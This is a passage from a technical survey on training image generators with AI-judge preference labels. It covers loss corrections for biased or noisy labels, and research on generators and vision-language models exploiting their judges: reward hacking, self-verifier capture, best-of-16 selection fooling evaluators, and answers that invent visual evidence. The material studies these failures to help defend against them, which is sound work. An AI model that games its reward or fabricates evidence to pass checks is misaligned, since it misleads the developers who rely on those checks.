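| Training labels | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 27.76 | 22.57 | 28.34 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 VLM, plain DPO | 21.71 | 27.39 | 22.61 | 28.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 VLM, corrected loss | 21.91 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 28.76 |
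| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 27.79 | 22.84 | 28.76 |

On SD1.5, adding uncorrected VLM labels was worse than leaving them out. On SDXL they helped, giving most of the available gain on HPSv2. They also raised PickScore for both generators on a second dataset, HPDv2. Plain DPO scored slightly higher than the corrected loss in one HPDv2 case (21.69 against 21.66 on SD1.5), although the paper describes plain DPO on mixed labels as consistently worse.

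All these differences are small, but using 5,000 human labels instead of 1,250 also raised SD1.5's PickScore by only 0.12.

The researchers then kept about 1,200 human labels and added more and more VLM labels. These are the PickScores for SD1.5:

| VLM labels | Plain DPO | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 |

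Plain DPO's performance improved at first and then declined, as expected if the VLM's errors are systematic. The larger sets may also have contained worse image pairs, since the original 5,000 came from a carefully filtered collection. With the corrected loss, adding VLM labels did no real harm, but even 26 times as many brought no lasting gain.

#### How the correction works

DPO can be written as a classification problem. For a pair in no particular order, let G be the probability of the first picture winning that the generator's margin implies. The label z is 1 if the first picture won and 0 if it lost. The DPO loss is then

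$$L(G, z) = -z \log G - (1-z)\log(1-G)$$

Call the judge's label ĝ. The corrected loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{mean}}\; L(G, \hat g) \;+\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}} \big[L(G, z) - L(G, \hat g)\big]$$

The first part uses the judge's label on every pair, including those that people labelled. The second part measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace the judge's. If people labelled a random sample of the pairs, the two terms with ĝ cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given.

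Because L is linear in z, the parts combine into a single loss with a new target for each human-labelled pair. With n human-labelled pairs out of N in total, that target is

$$w = \hat g + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \hat g)$$

Here N/n is 4. If the judge gave a pair the label 0 and a person gave it 1, the target is 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. If the judge gave it 1 and the person gave it 0, the target is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. If the judge and the person agree, the target is the label they both gave.

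A target of 4 is not a valid probability, but averaging it with other targets can give the correct label. Suppose the judge makes the same mistake on four similar pairs, always preferring a glossy picture to an accurate one. A person will have labelled about one of the four. The targets are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1, the correct label. This averaging corrects the mistake only if the generator learns roughly the same thing from all four pairs.

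The gradient with respect to the margin is G − w, so at the start of training, when G is 0.5, a target of 4 produces a gradient seven times as large as an ordinary label of 1 does. With a target of 4, the gradient also never reaches zero, so a generator that memorised the pair could keep lowering the loss without limit. The paper's theory excludes this by assuming that margins stay bounded. In practice, the short training runs (1,000 steps for SD1.5 and 100 for SDXL) probably help.

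With 80% agreement, only about 250 of the 1,250 human-labelled pairs contain a disagreement, and the correction depends entirely on those 250. In the run with 98,800 VLM labels, N/n is about 83, so each disagreement has a far larger effect on the correction, and so does chance.

#### What the correction assumes

The human-labelled pairs must be a random sample of the full set, or the loss must adjust for the difference. Many developers have human labels only for an older dataset, with outputs from other models. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, handle this case for language models. They use the same correction but weight each human-labelled pair by

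$$\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where π_AI is the model that wrote the answers for the AI-labelled set and π_human is the one that wrote them for the human-labelled set. The weight is large for pairs that would be common in the AI-labelled set but are rare in the human-labelled one. Diffusion models make this harder because their output probabilities aren't available exactly.

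The judge must also be a model that hasn't been trained on the same human labels, or it may reproduce them and leave few disagreements to learn from. When the researchers broke this rule by using the generator's own preferences as the extra labels, SDXL's PickScore rose only from 22.57 to 22.62.

Finally, the method treats human labels as the truth. In the disagreements that *DeDPO* shows, the VLM's choices closely followed requested styles such as "painting", while people tended to choose the more photorealistic picture, even if it didn't match part of the prompt. The correction moves the generator towards the human choice in these cases, though a developer who cares most about prompt-following might prefer the VLM's choice.

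#### How strong the evidence is

A test with CLIP labels casts doubt on the explanation for SD1.5. CLIP's labels matched people's on only about 50% of pairs, so they should have been nearly useless. But the corrected loss scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's (21.91) and well above the human labels alone (21.76). Most of the gain on SD1.5 may therefore come from the way the new loss weights the human labels, rather than from information in the VLM's labels. The SDXL results fit the explanation better, since CLIP's labels gave 22.57, no better than the human labels alone, and Qwen's gave 22.83.

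No people rated the images. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which also supplied some of the 5,000 training pairs. PickScore therefore partly measures how well a generator has learned the preferences of that dataset's labellers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also compared SDXL's pictures on 200 prompts. On general preference and visual appeal, it chose the corrected model about 57% of the time and the one with 5,000 human labels 27–31% of the time. The learned metrics gave these two models almost equal scores. Gemini may favour a generator that learned mostly from another VLM, but that can't fully explain the result, because it also preferred the corrected model to one trained with plain DPO on the same labels in 76–78% of comparisons.

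### Corrections that need no human labels

Several methods change the loss without using any trusted labels. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite verdict. If L(w, l) is the DPO loss with the recorded winner and loser, and ε is the assumed flip rate, then

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

With ε = 0.2, training stops raising the generator's implied probability of preferring a pair's winner once it reaches 80%. This limits how far one wrong verdict can move the generator.

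The robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues subtracts the opposite verdict's loss instead:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2, the recorded winner has a target of 1.33 instead of 1, and the loser has a target of −0.33 instead of 0. A wrong verdict does more harm than under plain DPO, but right verdicts also have more weight, and they outnumber wrong ones. On average, the effect of random flips cancels exactly.

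The table shows what each loss would learn from unlimited data. The first column of results uses the 90% preference with 20% random flips. The second uses two equally good pictures and the judge with the 55% colour bias.

| Loss | Random flips (truth: 90%) | Biased judge (truth: 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 74% | 55% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 64% | 53% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 90% | 58% |
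| Corrected with human labels | 90% | 50% |

Label smoothing weakens every preference, right or wrong. Robust DPO corrects for random flips but makes the bias worse, because it adjusts the judge's 55% preference for saturated colour up to 58%, as if random flips had lowered it. At β = 0.1, that would raise the share of outputs with saturated colour from 10% to 76%, compared with 45% without the adjustment.

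Robust DPO can work very well when the errors are random and the flip rate is known. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the reviews from robust DPO averaged a positivity score of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest finding it by cross-validation.

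The *DeDPO* researchers compared random and VLM errors directly on SD1.5, with about 20% of the labels wrong in each case. These are PickScores:

| Loss | VLM's errors | Random flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Corrected with human labels | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Label smoothing improved results when labels were flipped at random but worsened them when the labels came from the VLM. Plain DPO still did better with the VLM's errors than with random ones, probably because a VLM makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, while random flips also reverse the obvious ones. So systematic errors aren't necessarily more damaging than random ones at the same error rate, but they are harder to remove.

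#### Reliability weighting

Reliability weighting is meant to find the wrong labels, whereas label smoothing and robust DPO treat every pair alike. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ removes the pair's effect, and 0 reverses its label. Training starts with every weight at 1. The method then lowers the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the partly trained model, trains again, and repeats.

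*PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's margin to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. Liang and colleagues instead discard the pairs with the highest loss, usually the top 20%.

Luo and colleagues tested several methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on preference data in which some labels had been randomly flipped. They used a reward model to compare each trained model with one trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. Label smoothing and robust DPO used the true flip rate.

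| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| *PLC-DPO* | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weighting | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods held up at every flip rate, but perhaps not mainly because they found the flipped labels. At most half of the pairs that reliability weighting flagged had flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* did just as well, even though its corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than random ones would. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped (52.8% and 53.8%). They may keep the model from fitting individual labels too closely, or the original dataset may already contain many errors.

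A single verdict also gives limited evidence about whether its label was flipped. Suppose a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, and the true preference is known exactly. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether the label flipped is still wrong 10% of the time for a 90% preference and 45% of the time for a 55% preference. Flipped labels on close pairs are therefore nearly impossible to find.

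Soft labels can record a judge's uncertainty about close pairs without requiring anyone to identify the wrong verdicts. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the DPO margin by 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the share of votes for the winner. If a judge picks the same picture in seven of ten calls, the factor is 0.4, and a pair with an even split has no effect on training. This reduces the influence of unstable verdicts but not of a consistent bias, since a pair still gets full weight if the judge picks the glossy picture in all ten calls.

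Reliability weighting has a similar weakness with systematic bias. It weights labels by how well they agree with the model's own preferences, which were learned from those labels. Once the model has learned to prefer saturated colour, the method gives more weight to verdicts for the saturated picture and less to correct verdicts against it.

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulations where flips either happened at random or depended on a feature unrelated to quality. They measured the angle between the learned preferences and the true ones, so a smaller number is better:

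| Method | Random flips | Flips that depend on a feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All labels correct | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| Plain DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| Reliability weighting | 0.378 | 0.566 |

Feature-dependent flips pulled the learned preferences much further from the true direction. Robust DPO did not reduce this error, and reliability weighting removed only a small part of it. Robust DPO did improve the learned strength of preferences, which this measure of direction does not include.

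#### When the developer can name the bias

A developer who suspects a particular bias can model it. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the probability that a label is flipped depend on features of each pair. Luo and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee holds only if its model of the flips is correct.

Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term b to the DPO margin m for a feature that the developer names in advance:

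$$L = -\log \sigma(m + b)$$

When only the winner has the feature, b is θ, the estimated strength of the bias. When only the loser has it, b is −θ, and when both or neither have it, b is zero. Training estimates θ along with the model's weights. If the judge favours saturated colour, training changes the generator less when the saturated picture wins and more when it loses.

The correction removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused in the signature experiment. With real annotators who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the extra length. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, so it would also block an increase that people wanted. The developer can set a different target rate, but has to choose it without help from the labels. The method also doesn't remove biases that the developer hasn't declared. When Ferrara and colleagues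 declared only one of the two signature traits, the bias toward the other remained, and the correction removed only part of the bias toward the declared one.

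## How a generator comes to exploit its judge

The wrong verdicts discussed so far concerned outputs the generator already produced, and DPO passed those errors on. Exploitation begins when training shifts the generator towards outputs the judge overrates. These outputs may be too rare at first to show up in any test of the judge. Even if a judge agrees with people about 95% of ordinary pictures, a generator can still exploit it if the other 5% includes something the generator can learn to draw every time.

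A generator may first inherit the judge's bias towards saturated colour and later exploit it, so the two problems overlap. Exploitation is easiest to explain in online reinforcement learning, where the judge scores every new output. DPO can also lead to exploitation, because the preference pairs leave much of the generator's behaviour undetermined. Whether it does depends on how developers choose the pairs and how often they collect new ones.

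### How DPO can exploit a judge it never queries

Picking the judge's favourite from several candidates is already a form of optimisation against the judge. Suppose a judge approves every correct picture and 5% of the incorrect ones, and the developer uses a random approved picture as the winner. The table shows how often the winner is an incorrect picture that the judge approved:

| Chance that one picture is correct | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates |
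| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 16% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 52% |

Sampling extra candidates does almost no harm on easy prompts. On prompts that the generator almost never gets right, it mostly raises the chance that the judge will mistake an incorrect image for a correct one. The rejected image in the resulting pair is usually incorrect too, so DPO trains the generator on whatever made the judge prefer one incorrect image to the other.

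Repeated rounds compound the effect. If 1% of pictures have a flaw that the judge always prefers, the winner among four has it 3.9% of the time. If the generator then learns to produce the flaw as often as its winners have it, three more rounds raise the winners' share to 15%, 47% and 92%. Four rounds of choosing among four pictures are then equivalent to one choice among 256. DPO doesn't copy the winners' proportions exactly, so these figures only roughly indicate the speed. Something similar may have happened when VLIC's model, which trained on fresh pairs, learned to smudge out text.

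The labelled pairs also don't fully determine what a generator trained with DPO will produce. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible outputs, A, B and C, and two contradictory verdicts, one for A over B and one for B over A. A judge whose verdict changes when the two outputs are swapped would produce such verdicts. If the reference model produces A and B equally often, any generator that also does so minimises the DPO loss. It could produce each half the time, or it could almost always produce C, which the judge has never seen.

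Real datasets leave far more undetermined, because possible outputs vastly outnumber labelled pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

This isn't quite exploitation, because the judge never approved those outputs. Training comes closer to exploitation when it exaggerates a feature that the labels favoured, as in the text experiment where a preference for three headings over two led to answers with 81 headings.

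### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues also measured how quality changes as direct preference training moves a text model away from its reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

They tested three losses. If m is the margin between winner and loser, DPO uses −log σ(m), IPO uses (m − 1)², and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m). As the margin grows past 1, DPO's loss keeps falling, SLiC's stays at zero, and IPO's rises.

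With each loss, they tried seven values of β. Win rates first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. When the constraint was weak, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A formula from earlier work on reward models in reinforcement learning fits these curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

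R is quality, and a and b are fitted constants. Under this formula, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact form probably doesn't matter much.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly fell at all. Length explained more of the change in output probabilities for the smallest model than for the larger ones, but a length penalty didn't prevent the decline. With DPO, neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted its win rate, so a developer who watched only those two numbers would miss the point where the win rate peaked.

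People provided the labels, so these models had no model judge to exploit. The decline was measured by GPT-4 rather than by people. The result shows that direct preference training on fixed pairs alone can continue well past the point where the model performs best. Later text experiments by Shi and colleagues and the Flow-DPO video experiments support this conclusion.

### What image generators learn from different rewards

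Most of the detailed evidence on image generators comes from online reinforcement learning. Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator, with several rewards and compared how each one changed the pictures (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, January 2026).

One reward was HPS, a small model that predicts human preferences. Training on it produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. For the 1-billion-parameter generator, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Two other rewards, an object detector called Grounding DINO and a fine-tuned VLM called ORM, checked whether the picture matched the prompt. Both led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the pictures were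 still oversaturated.

All these rewards also led to malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether rewards could detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one with a visible artifact and one without. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy column:

| Reward | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the flawed picture | Accuracy |
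| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The accuracies don't distinguish ties from wrong preferences, which affect training differently. Grounding DINO, ORM and UnifiedReward usually scored the clean picture higher when their scores differed, but they often gave both pictures the same score. Such a reward puts little pressure on the generator to avoid artifacts. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed picture the higher score more often than not, so they could encourage artifacts. A developer using DPO could discard the ties, but the wrong preferences would go into the training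 pairs.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unintended artifacts. An automatic procedure used about 200 labelled examples to reword the question so that the score would separate clean pictures from flawed ones. If those examples overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 0.80 is too high.

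Adding ArtifactReward to training made pictures more realistic, according to GPT-4o's scores on the WISE benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.547 for realism before this training, 0.475 after training on HPS alone, and 0.661 after training on both rewards. Its aesthetics score was lower with both rewards than with HPS alone (0.582 against 0.653), which may simply reflect less saturated colour.

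However, training the 1-billion-parameter model on HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so a generator can exploit a reward and still end up better than it started. No people rated the final pictures, and the GPT-4o scores need some caution because even the best VLM judges in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* often disagreed with people on WISE prompts.

Another reward produced different distortions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a reward model from a diffusion model and trained it on about 800,000 preference pairs. They then used it in online reinforcement learning with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward and PickScore, which they had kept out of training, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style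 when the prompt didn't specify realism.

Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score pictures with people higher, which explains why the generator added people who weren't in the prompt. The reward model wasn't a VLM, so this kind of exploitation isn't limited to VLM judges. Penalizing the generator for moving away from its original version delayed the exploitation.

### Picking the best of 16 pictures

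Exploitation can also happen through selection alone, without training on the chosen pictures. Bhatnagar tested this in November 2026 in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew 16 pictures for each of 398 prompts. The VLM picker, InternVL3.5-8B, answered yes or no to whether each picture showed what the prompt described, and the picture with the highest probability of "yes" was selected.

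Bhatnagar compared each pick with one picture from a version of the same generator trained with online reinforcement learning, where an object detector supplied the reward. The table shows the share of pictures each evaluator considered correct. The two automatic judges saw the same pictures as people did in the first check.

| Evaluator | Best of 16 | One picture after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
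| People, first check | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| People, second check | 71.1% | 77.6% |
| VLM judge (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% |

People found that the picks trailed the other model's pictures by 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but the VLM judge's ratings showed no gap. The judge approved 95% of the correct pictures from both sources, but it also approved 34.7% of the incorrect picks, compared with 18.8% of the other model's incorrect pictures. The resulting false approvals, about 41 against 18, were enough to hide the difference.

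Bhatnagar's explanation is that the picker had preferred each pick to 15 other pictures, so an incorrect pick was likely to contain an error that VLMs overlook. The judge and the picker came from different model families, although both contain Qwen3 language models. Two other VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, also approved the incorrect picks too readily.

The detector judge erred in the opposite direction, giving a gap about twice as large as the one people found in the first check. It marked as correct 89.7% of the correct pictures from the trained model but only 78.9% of the correct picks. It worked much like the detector that had supplied the training reward, and used the same colour classifier. So reinforcement learning had improved the generator by human standards, but a judge resembling the reward overstated its lead.

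#### What this means for preference pairs

A developer who pairs the best candidate with the worst also picks the judge's favourite as the winner, so the judge's accuracy on random pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on the winners. Having a second VLM check the winners, or using a different VLM as the evaluation judge as the furniture and SearchGen studies did, may not help much, because even a VLM from another family may miss the same flaws.

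The 5.5-point gap came from the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another. On those prompts the picks trailed by 37 points in the first check, while on the other 319 they were about 2 points ahead, a difference that could be chance. When people looked through eight of the original generator's pictures for each position prompt, they found a correct one only 52% of the time. In many cases the picker may have had no correct picture to choose, so not all of the gap came from its mistakes.

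A developer using DPO would face the same shortage. If all the candidates put the objects in the wrong places, the best-against-worst pair still has a winner, and training moves the generator towards whatever made the judge prefer it. Qwen-Image's annotators could mark the whole set as unsatisfactory, but this avoids the problem only if the labeller notices the mistake.

Unlike in DPO labelling, the picker in this test scored pictures separately instead of comparing them. It also chose from 16 pictures, while many DPO pipelines use between four and eight. The false-approval rates are for selected pictures from one generator and unselected pictures from another, so some of the difference may come from the generators. A picker with 38 billion parameters narrowed the gap to 2.3 points in the second check, though Bhatnagar warns that part of that improvement may be chance.

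The human evidence is fairly strong. Bhatnagar decided on the first human check after seeing the automatic results, but planned the second before generating its images. Two researchers who had not helped design the study supplied nearly all the labels. However, the human checks covered only one base generator, and the prompts followed templates also used in the reinforcement learning, which may have favoured the trained model.

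### When the judge shares weights with the generator

Some generators judge their own pictures, as OSPO's did. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studies this in online reinforcement learning, where the reward was the model's tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture matched the prompt. The paper calls it "self-verifier capture" when this reward rises while independent scores fall.

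In one version, they kept a frozen copy of the weights that the judge used. In the other, the judge and the generator shared weights that kept changing during training. The generator, Scale-RAE, got worse in both versions:

| Judge's weights | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | −7.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Shared with the generator | −9.4 points | −3.9 points |

These two benchmarks test whether pictures match their prompts. With the frozen judge, the generator could gain reward only by finding pictures that the judge overrated. The pictures still looked coherent and varied but got details wrong. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Someone looking only for broken or repetitive pictures would probably have missed the problem.

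When the generator and judge shared weights, training also changed the judge. Chen and Pan set aside a fixed collection of good and bad pictures before training and rescored it throughout. The shared judge's AUC for ranking them fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is chance. No gradient passed through the reward, so the judge got worse only as a side effect of updating the generator.

Freezing the judge prevented this damage but left it out of date. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the frozen judge and a panel of three outside reward models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then ran five rounds of 2,000 steps and retrained the judge between rounds on its own labels for the latest pictures. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly each time, but its peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

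The repair lets the judge change with the generator for 250 steps and then freezes it. After that, the outside panel scores about one picture in 16, mostly when the frozen judge and the current model start to disagree, and its scores help correct those of the other pictures. The judge also scores each picture at several noise levels. Scale-RAE's GenEval score was 0.495 before training, 0.449 after training with a frozen judge and no outside scores, and 0.602 with the full repair. The score was 0.560 when Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged every picture.

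The repair also worked on a stronger generator, Show-o2, raising its GenEval score from 0.730 to 0.792. These scores are all automatic. A generator might still learn to exploit the outside panel of HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, because two of the three did poorly or only moderately in related tests for malformed objects.

DPO with a self-judging generator is less exposed within a round, because the model records its verdicts before the update. But if the updated generator labels the next round, any damage to its judgment will affect the new verdicts. The five rounds of self-labelling suggest this could get worse with repetition, but they used reinforcement learning, and the effect may differ under DPO.

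### Invented evidence in answers about images

Models that answer questions about images can exploit a reward by giving the right answer and inventing the evidence for it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that answered a chart question correctly but described visual evidence that wasn't in the chart. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this response gets the same reward as one based on a careful reading of the chart.

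They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters using online reinforcement learning. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then decided which answers had exploited the reward. These are the shares on questions with a clear right decision:

| What the reward checks | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
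| Form of the answer, with a strong incentive to refuse | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also keywords from the reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer reduced exploitation at every model size. Adding the check for visual evidence increased it again in all four models, though only by 2 to 3 points. A model could pass that check by naming objects, whether or not it had used them to reach the answer.

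Yao and colleagues also compared the trained models with versions from before reinforcement learning. In several settings, exploitation was more common among the answers whose reward had risen than among all answers. This suggests that training had created new failures, not just left old ones in place. In a simpler example, a chart experiment rewarded only the format of the answer, and the reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy rose to 1.1 times.

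In another chart experiment, a VLM judged whether the visual evidence was real, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence checks help when the checker is reliable. This is plausible and fits the DPO results from RLAIF-V, where a VLM checked answers claim by claim. But the keyword check and the VLM check were tested on different tasks. The same VLM also supplied the reward and measured exploitation, so some of the 1.5-point improvement may come from answers that passed this VLM's check without being better supported by the chart.

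## Safeguards and how well they hold

A developer can guard against a judge's mistakes by removing doubtful pairs before training, limiting how far the generator follows the judge during training, and measuring the result afterwards without relying on the judge. Each safeguard requires labels or computation, or gives up some real improvement, and most of them can miss errors that several models share.

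### Agreement between unlike judges

A second judge can catch some of the errors that survive the two-order rule, provided its own errors are different.

Suppose two judges each label 80% of pairs correctly, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The developer therefore keeps 68% of the pairs, and 0.64/0.68, or about 94%, of their labels are correct. This requires running a second judge and discarding the other 32% of pairs. If the judges instead err on exactly the same pairs, they always agree, and the labels are still only 80% correct.

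Real judges fall somewhere in between. For two judges with the same accuracy a, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of agreed labels that are correct is

$$\frac{a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)}{a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2\rho\,a(1-a)}$$

| Correlation of errors | Pairs kept | Agreed labels that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 84% |
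| 1 | 100% | 80% |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations for judges of text. The ten judges were five open models, each prompted in two ways, and their average correlation was 0.21. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across six frontier models, the correlation was about the same between models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40), so choosing a judge from another company made almost no difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models, but in that study sharing a developer or an architecture raised them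 too.

A second judge needs to be accurate as well as different from the first. The errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. At the accuracies that Hossain and colleagues measured (89% and 66% on average), those two would agree on about 65% of pairs and be right on 93% of them. Two frontier judges with a correlation of 0.42 would agree on 89% of pairs and be right on 94% of them. The need for accuracy also fits Seo's finding that agreement with a weaker VLM kept the wrong picks.

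Requiring two judges to agree removes most of the mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those that both make, such as a bias toward glossy pictures. The labels become more accurate on average, though a larger share of the remaining errors is systematic.

#### Why a second VLM may make the same mistakes

The evidence on VLMs comes mostly from question answering rather than picture comparison. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 VLMs from 8 families were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5–6.5% of questions, shared errors made the majority wrong even though the best single model was right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained VLMs ignored the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer. Two judges that behave this way could both read OPNE on the apple picture as OPEN, because the prompt leads them to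 expect that word.

VLMs from different companies may learn from overlapping data and be trained in similar ways. They sometimes share parts, as the picker and the judge did in the best-of-16 study. Developers also tend to give both judges the same instructions, which leave the same questions open, such as whether a misspelled sign is worse than an extra apple. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible causes, but could not separate their effects.

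Tools that work differently from a VLM, such as an object detector, a text reader or the LPIPS measure in VLIC, probably share fewer of its errors. But each checks only one aspect of a picture, and a generator can learn to satisfy that check.

#### Testing the filter

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested a rule that keeps a preference label only when three language models agree on it. On corrections of written English, the unanimous labels matched the human preference in 77.4% of cases, compared with 57.9% for the split decisions that the rule discarded. These percentages seem to come from only 31 and 19 pairs, so the gap could be due to chance.

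Hossain and colleagues tried more elaborate filters that give less weight to judges with shared errors. The filters helped only when they matched the kind of shared error in the data, and a method for choosing among filters picked a plain majority vote on all eight outside datasets. Low correlation between judges' votes also doesn't guarantee a reliable majority. When the researchers created a group of errors shared by position-biased judges, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority became less reliable.

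The simplest check is to have people label about 100 pairs, the number this selection method used, and count how many of the agreed labels are wrong. The check needs to be repeated whenever the judge changes.

### Limits on distance and rules for stopping

Both β in DPO and the KL penalty in online reinforcement learning keep the generator near outputs that the judge can assess, at the cost of some real improvement. They limit how far the generator moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement. Suppose 1% of its pictures have a flaw that the judge likes. Raising that share to 50% while changing nothing else gives a KL divergence of

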